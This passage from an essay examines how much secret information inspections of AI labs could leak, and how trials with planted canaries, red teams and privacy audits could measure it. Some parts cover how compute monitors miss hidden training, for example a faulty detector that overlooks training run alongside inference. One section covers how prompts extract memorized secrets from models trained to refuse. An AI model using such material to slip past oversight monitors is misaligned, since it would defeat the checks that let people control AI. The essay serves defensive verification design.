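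Whole-lab inspection would avoid the loop by granting nearly all the access at the start. It would work only if governments feared AI enough to accept the exposure. According to AI Frontiers, a crisis could make them that afraid. Daley prefers what he calls *filterability*, meaning that the host can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but doubts that it settles whether such checks could work against a state.

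### Clues to military use

AI Frontiers does not discuss military work inside the companies it would open, though a government may be least willing to expose that work. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once. A monitor checking the size of training runs might learn which facilities support national-security work, where the bottlenecks are and how quickly the state could mobilize more computing power.

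Whether the armed forces use a particular cluster is one bit of information, but an adversary would like to know this for every cluster. If a country has fifty data centers and the armed forces use five, there are about 2.1 million possible sets of five, so identifying the right set takes about 21 bits, less than three letters of plain text. The adversary could use that information as a list of targets.

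An inspector can piece together classified information without reading a classified document. They may learn from staff records that some engineers hold security clearances, and from door logs that only those engineers enter a certain floor. A customer list can reveal a military customer by name, or because the host has replaced only that customer's name with a number. Classifiers can infer the topics of conversations from encrypted traffic, and an inspector with access to the queries could read the topics directly. Even total usage could reveal military use if it jumps whenever the country holds a military exercise.

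Each of these clues may have an innocent explanation, but together they can be strong evidence. Suppose an inspector starts with a 10% suspicion that a cluster does military work, then finds three independent clues that are each three times as common at military clusters as at civilian ones. One clue raises her estimate to 25%, and all three raise it to 75%. A host that reviews each disclosure separately might approve all three without noticing how much they reveal together.

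### Refused rooms and separate sites

Keeping inspectors away from military work itself reveals information if hosts refuse access more often at military sites. Suppose hosts close a room to inspectors at 60% of military clusters and at 5% of civilian ones, where the reason might be safety or a trade secret. Among 1,000 clusters, of which 100 are military, there would be 60 refusals at military clusters and 45 at civilian ones. A refusal would therefore raise the probability that a cluster is military from 10% to 57%, without the inspector seeing inside the room. The maximal leakage from these refusal rates is 0.63 bits.

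Anthropic's decision to drop the check on its computing power raises the same problem in a commercial setting. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not reached any conclusion by then. Readers may assume that the split of computing power looked bad for safety or, more generously, that the work was taking too long. Anthropic cannot easily correct a wrong guess without disclosing the figures.

A host can make refusals uninformative by refusing equally often everywhere. The agreement could require exactly one closed room at every site, whether or not the host has anything to put in it. Inspectors would then learn nothing about military use from the closed room, as long as its size and location did not depend on what was inside. The host could also easily use the room to cheat, so the parties would have to limit how much computing it could support. A room with a 50-kilowatt power supply, for example,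 can run only a few dozen current AI chips. That is enough for some military analysis but far too few to train a leading model.

Larger military workloads would need their own buildings. A state could keep its military computing out of the data centers that inspectors visit, but exempting the military sites from inspection would identify them. If the state exempted exactly the five military data centers out of fifty, it would reveal all 21 bits at once. Exempting fifteen civilian ones as well would reveal only about 7 bits, but it would close two-fifths of the state's data centers to inspectors. Satellites may already have revealed some military sites, and exempting those would reveal little more.

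The exempt sites would also need a limit on their computing power, or the host could move a forbidden training run into one of them. Inspectors might count chips as they leave the factory and meter each site's power from outside the fence, but both methods would reveal how much computing power the armed forces have. Separating military from commercial computing would also cost money, because a military that now rents spare commercial capacity would have to build its own and leave some of it idle in peacetime.

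Separate buildings would also not protect a model that both the military and civilians use. If the armed forces run a copy of a commercial model, an inspector who learns its architecture or weaknesses at a civilian company also learns those of the military version.

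## How a trial could measure leakage

The secrets protected in the cases described so far range from the shape of a warhead to a company's research forecasts. The table compares eight of these cases.

| Case | Secret protected | What the inspector receives | Limit on leakage | What testers checked | What stayed unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field Test 34 (1967) | Warhead designs | Whatever each level of access showed | Access rules, with no figure | Classified items exposed, and correct calls | The harm each item would do |
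| UK–Norway barrier | Isotope ratio and warhead design | A red or green light | One bit per run | Accuracy on plutonium samples | What someone could copy from the detector |
| Princeton comparison | Warhead design | Bubble totals | Zero for an exact match | Seven totals for each arrangement of metal cubes | Leakage after a fault or mismatch |
| Kimpson's current monitor | Architecture and customers' work | The full recording of a chip's current | None | Detection of hidden training | Everything else in the recording |
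| Sealed evaluation room | Weights, data and customers' traffic | Hashes and short verdicts | A fault budget that nobody has set | A few components | Leakage through faults and side channels |
| FlashProve | Weights | Proofs | Proved zero knowledge | The mathematics and the speed | Leaks from the software and the chip |
| Rowstron's software auditor | Private files | One of four answers | 80 bits per session | Accuracy on public code | What a determined inspector could infer |
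| METR at Anthropic | Research data and forecasts | Most of the evidence, though the public sees a redacted version | Redactions, with no figure | No published test | What METR's staff remember |

Only Field Test 34 counted what inspectors could learn, and its hosts did not try to hide anything. Most of the later tests checked whether the inspector would get the right answer. Princeton's matching cubes and FlashProve's computer-checked theorems do address secrecy, but only for cases where everything works as designed.

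The methods differ more in their limits on leakage than in the tests they need, so where a trial should look for leaks depends on the method. With FlashProve or the software auditor, a proof or a count already limits what the output can reveal, so testers should attack the timing, the software and the hardware. A current recording has no such limit, so testers should start with its output.

A proof sets an upper limit on leakage, while a successful attack sets a lower limit, because it shows that at least that much information got out. The true amount is somewhere between the two.

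### A trial protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis of methods from privacy research, side-channel research and arms control. It is not an existing standard.

1. The host writes down what the inspection should reveal and what it must not reveal, sorted into weights, architecture, training data and military use.
2. A test director who works for neither side fills a facility with canaries in place of the real secrets. Random draws decide what they are, and the director makes a cryptographic commitment to each.
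3. Analysts guess each secret before the inspection and state how confident they are.
4. Inspectors work as they would in a real inspection, without hunting for the canaries.
5. A red team receives all the inspectors' notes, devices and recordings, questions the inspectors, and guesses the secrets.
6. A control group with similar skills and the same amount of time guesses the secrets from public information alone.
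7. The director opens the commitments and scores each kind of secret separately.

Canaries let the host take part without risking real secrets. They also give the director a definite right answer to score against, which the UK–Norway exercises lacked.

The red team plays the intelligence service that a real inspector might report to. It needs to question the inspectors because notes are a poor record of what people have seen, as Field Test 34 showed.

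The early guesses show what the analysts believed before anyone entered the building. The control group shows how much people can work out just by thinking for longer. If the control group guesses a randomly drawn secret better than chance, either the draw was faulty or the group learned the secret some other way. If the agreed result contains information about a secret, a second control group should receive that result too. For example, if an agreement discloses total training computation, anyone can estimate the model's size from it, and only what the red team learns beyond that estimate is leakage.

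The director should also have some mock hosts break the rules, so the trial measures detection and leakage on the same visits. Some visits should include deliberate faults, since the warhead comparisons were most likely to expose secrets when something went wrong.

A failure to find leaks means little unless the red team could have found one. Kimpson had the same problem with the current monitor. One badly calibrated version seemed to be working because it raised no alarms on declared work, but it flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, while the working version flagged 100%. Running some known training exposed the fault immediately. A different faulty version passed that check but missed training that ran alongside inference. The director should therefore plant deliberate leaks, from obvious to very faint, and see which ones the red team can detect.

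The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Secret | What the director plants | Control group correct | Red team correct | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A random block of 1,000 weights | 0 of 300 blocks | 0 of 300 blocks | No recoveries |
| Architecture | Twenty choices with sixteen options each | 6% of choices | 45% of choices | 2.8 bits per choice |
| Training data | Half of 6,000 made-up documents | 50% of documents | 53% of documents | 0.08 bits per document |
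| Military use | A mock military job, if a coin lands heads | 50% of visits | 70% of visits | 0.49 bits per visit |

The last column gives min-entropy leakage. An overall average would hide the differences between categories. A host with these results could be fairly comfortable about its weights but would still have good reason to refuse the inspection, because of what it could reveal about the architecture and the military work.

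### Scoring a planted secret

Privacy researchers have planted canaries in training data for years to find out what a model memorizes. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) describes a widely used score called *exposure*, which it credits to Carlini and colleagues. Testers plant a random secret, such as an ID number in a sentence, and then rank every possible value by how likely the trained model considers it:

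exposure = log2 |R| − log2 (rank of the true value)

Here |R| is the number of possible values. If there are a million possible codes and the true one ranks eighth, the exposure is about 17 bits. In an inspection, the red team would do the ranking, using whatever the inspectors brought out. Even a random ranking scores 1.4 bits on average, because the true value sometimes lands near the top by chance, so the red team's score should be compared with the control group's, not with zero.

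*Membership inference* is the easier task of determining whether a known item was in the training data. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 unusual emails. They mixed half of them into a collection of real emails from the energy company Enron and kept the other half out. After training a 12-billion-weight model on the collection, they measured how much the probability it assigned to each generated email had increased. If the probabilities rise more for the included emails than for the others, the difference reveals which emails were in the training data.

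The same team also tried to reconstruct text by showing the model the first 50 tokens of each planted email and checking whether it could supply the next ten. Some endings are easy to guess from ordinary English, so the team subtracted the number of successes on emails the model had never seen. The control group in an inspection trial corrects for guessing in the same way.

An inspector might take away a model's responses without having direct access to the model. Mitchell and colleagues tested a similar case. They planted emails in a model's training data, had the model write 100,000 new emails, and trained a second model on those. The second model still favored the planted emails. The signal was much weaker than with direct access, but it did not depend on the first model repeating anything word for word. A red team could try this on the responses that testers received in an evaluation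 such as AVERI's. Leaks were easy to find in the experiment because, in the main tests, each planted email appeared ten times and the planted emails made up 6.4% of the training data. A document that appears once would probably leak less.

The choice of canary can determine whether a trial detects a leak. When Mitchell and colleagues trained with differential privacy, their own canaries leaked in cases where every older type showed no significant leak, so an auditor using only the older types would have missed it. Canaries can also affect each other. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that adding more of them can sharply increase how much a model memorizes, which makes it hard to apply the measurements to real data.

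If a canary looks out of place, the host can find it and remove it, or guard it better than its real secrets. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) checked whether someone preparing DNA data for training could pick out the planted sequences. The canaries were 64 letters long and the real sequences 256, so length alone would have been enough to identify them. A mock military job has to pass a similar check. If it is the only job on the cluster that starts at midnight, the red team may learn to recognize the mock job without learning anything about real military work.

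### How far measured leakage falls below proved limits

Differential privacy comes with a proved value of ε. Researchers audit that value by attacking it. They run the procedure many times with a canary and many times without, and an attacker guesses which runs included it. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives the formula:

ε ≥ ln [(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate]

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the canary in which the attacker says it is there, and the false positive rate is the share of runs without the canary in which the attacker says it is there.

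Suppose a host adds noise to its job counts and promises an ε of 0.5, with δ at zero. Testers produce 200 counts with a canary job in the log and 200 without. The red team says "present" for 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. The ratio is 6, and its natural logarithm is 1.8. Part of that difference could be luck, so a careful auditor uses a low estimate of the first rate (23.7%) and a high estimate of the second (9.0%). The natural logarithm of their ratio is 0.97, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true ε is at least 0.97 and that the host's software breaks the promise. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that an audit produces a lower bound, and that a guarantee fails if this bound is above the claimed value. If the host had promised an ε of 2, the same audit would have neither refuted nor confirmed the promise.

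Measured values are often far below proved ones. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) audited the standard method of training models with differential privacy at a proved ε of 10, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 22,000. For each test, they trained 200 models with a planted image and 200 without it. They then repeated the test with a filter that removes unusual images during training but doesn't change the proved ε.

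| Planted image | Training images | Measured ε | Measured ε with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered to fool the model | Handwritten digits | 3.03 | 0 |
| Slightly altered to fool the model | Photographs | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | Handwritten digits | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | Photographs | 0.47 | 0 |
| Built to differ from the rest of the data | Handwritten digits | 3.46 | 0 |
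| Built to differ from the rest of the data | Photographs | 2.93 | 0 |

Even the highest of these figures corresponds to a factor of only about 32. Modi and colleagues point out that other audits of the same training method have come within 30% of the proved limit, so a low figure does not necessarily mean that the proof is too pessimistic. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025), which also found a large gap, gives three reasons for it. The attackers could not see intermediate steps of the training, the proved value may be higher than the true one, and the auditing method itself can miss part of the leakage. Only the second reason would suggest that a host could safely allow more inspections than its leakage budget permits.

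The number of runs also limits the ε that a trial can establish. With 200 runs of each kind, a red team that made no mistakes could establish an ε of only about 4.0 by the formula above. Modi and colleagues used statistical shortcuts to draw stronger results from their 400 models, but they warn that these shortcuts can overstate the result.

A score near zero for the filter may show mainly that it is good at spotting the planted images, because it removes them before the model can memorize them. Modi and colleagues accept that either the true leakage is lower than the proof suggests or researchers need better tests. They also tested the filter against an attack that had already broken an earlier defense called HAMP, which hides how confident a model is in its answers. The attack uses only the answers themselves. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 28.5% of the planted images under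 HAMP and about 1% under the filter. Tests without this attack would have made HAMP look much safer than it was.

A leakage budget should therefore use the proved figure wherever a proof exists. A measured figure can show that a system leaks more than promised, but it can't justify more visits.

### How many attempts are enough

A trial in which nobody recovers the secret does not show that the recovery rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no recoveries in *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

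p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 attempts the answer is 9.5%. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses the same arithmetic to work out how many records an inspector must check to catch a cheating host, and its figures apply equally to leaks:

| Independent attempts, no recoveries | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
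| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

To support a ceiling of 1% on the red team's success rate, a trial needs about 300 attempts if none succeed and about 473 if one does.

These rates apply to a single visit. With 20 visits a year, the number of challenge inspections in one draft treaty, a 1% risk per visit becomes an 18% risk of losing the secret at least once during the year. A 9.5% risk per visit, which is still compatible with thirty clean attempts, becomes an 86% risk.

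The table doesn't work for a secret of one bit, because anyone can guess it half the time. Instead, the director has to compare the red team's score with 50%. If the team is right in 150 of 300 visits, its true success rate could still be as high as 55%, which would mean a leak of 0.13 bits per visit. If an inspector with that success rate made 20 independent visits to the same cluster and went with the majority of her guesses, she would be right about two times in three.

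This assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts on one recording are not. Suppose testers cut a long recording of a chip's current into 300 pieces, and the red team fails on every one. The pieces share a chip, a model, a sensor and a day. If the sensor was loose, all 300 attempts would have failed for the same reason, and the trial would in effect have produced one result. In Kimpson's data, parts of one recording resembled each other more than they resembled recordings from other days. A detector fitted to about four minutes of one recording treated 11% of the rest of that recording as unfamiliar, but 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

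Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a trial consists of 30 visits with ten attempts each, and results within a visit have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth only

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1% to 5.3%. If the results within each visit are always the same, the trial is back to 30 attempts and 9.5%. Asking more analysts to study the same recordings may turn up a better attack, but it says nothing new about how other sites, models or days would turn out. To get more independent attempts, the director has to change those.

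Three hundred full inspections by human teams would be impractical. The UK and Norway managed three exercises in two years, and three clean results would allow a true leakage rate of up to 63%. A practical trial would have to test automated tools and human teams separately. It could run sensors, network taps and software auditors automatically hundreds of times, with new canaries each time. There would still be few human visits, and the director would have to report the high upper limit on leakage that so few visits leave possible.

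### Finding a leak and certifying that there is none

Once the red team has found a leak, anyone can confirm it by comparing the recovered secret with the commitment, but showing that no leak exists requires ruling out every attack. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how large this difference can be. They trained language models to memorize made-up 16-character secrets and then, to varying degrees, to refuse to reveal them. For each of 48 pairings of a secret with a model version, they tried all 4,096 prompts on a fixed list, so they knew exactly which of those prompts revealed the secret.

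In 30 of the 48 combinations, at least one prompt extracted the secret. A tester who tried only 256 of the 4,096 prompts, chosen at random, would on average have found nothing in 41% of those 30 combinations. If only one prompt works, the tester needs to try 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. If none of 256 random prompts extracts the secret, as many as 46 of the 4,096 could still do so, at 95% confidence.

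Trying the whole list also missed a secret that the model could leak. The secret did not leak when the model handled all 4,096 prompts one at a time, but it leaked once when the model handled the same prompts in groups of eight. An automated search with different prompts also recovered it. The search's results depended heavily on the number of queries. In a larger set of models, it failed to recover 82% of the secrets after 16 queries each, but only 51% after 256.

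Feng and Stiller also prove that checking a supplied leak is fast, but that certifying that no prompt produces one is, for models in general, a problem with no known efficient solution. Models with a sufficiently simple structure are exceptions. A trusted filter that replaces any leaking output with a safe one also gives a guarantee without a search. The difficulty of certification is a strong argument for devices that can only output "pass" or "fail", since nobody has to search their answers for hidden content, though the side channels still need to be searched.

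Several other risks lie outside what a trial can measure:

- An inspector can store a recording and analyze it again in ten years. As Modi and colleagues say of their own measure, new attacks can only raise the figure. The director could keep the trial's recordings, leave some canaries unrevealed and invite new red teams to try again every year. This would give some warning, but it could not retrieve recordings that inspectors had already taken home.
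- The inspector's government may have AI models or specialists that the red team lacks. A trial that limits the red team to commercial tools measures what commercial tools can do.
- Material from many visits can reveal what no single visit does, because noise averages out. The red team should therefore attack each visit separately and then all of them together. Even so, a trial of ten visits says little about the hundredth.
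- A real attacker can practice. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that a government can build a copy of the equipment, test attacks on it in secret, and use only the reliable ones. The average success rate in a trial, which includes all the red team's failed ideas, may be much lower than the rate a host would face.

### Who may see the results

A full report on leakage would explain which sensor exposes which secret and how to extract that secret. Anyone who obtained the report would have instructions for attacking every facility that uses the same equipment. Canaries keep real secrets out of the report, but the methods it describes would still work on real secrets.

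Both sides also have reasons to distort the result. A host that wants fewer inspections benefits from a high leakage figure, while the inspector's government benefits from a low one. If that government's experts on the red team find a good attack, they may save it for a real inspection instead of reporting it. The host should therefore send its own best attackers as well, and both teams should work on identical material.

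Each team can commit to its guesses before the director reveals the canaries. Everyone can then check that a team recovered, say, nine of twenty design choices, without learning how it did so. But a host that knew the canaries could pass them to its own team to inflate the figure. The director would have to keep the canaries from both governments, which is hard on machines that the host owns and operates, so a neutral site would be safer.

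The two sides could agree in advance on who sees what:

| Audience | What it could see |
|---|---|
| Host | Everything, including the methods its own team used, so that it can repair the leaks |
| Inspector's government | The test plan, the number of independent attempts, and the score for each kind of secret |
| Public | The test plan before the trial, and afterward whether each score stayed under its agreed ceiling |

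Even this arrangement reveals something, because the inspector's government can guess where the leak was if the host asks for a new filter on the power meter. If the public version says just "under the ceiling", it convinces only people who already trust the test, a weakness Cotra also found in METR's verdicts. Publishing the plan first would help, because the host could not quietly drop a test that went badly. The testers of Lucid Computing's equipment have promised to publish even bad results, but that is easier for a startup's product than it would be for a cluster that the armed forces might use.
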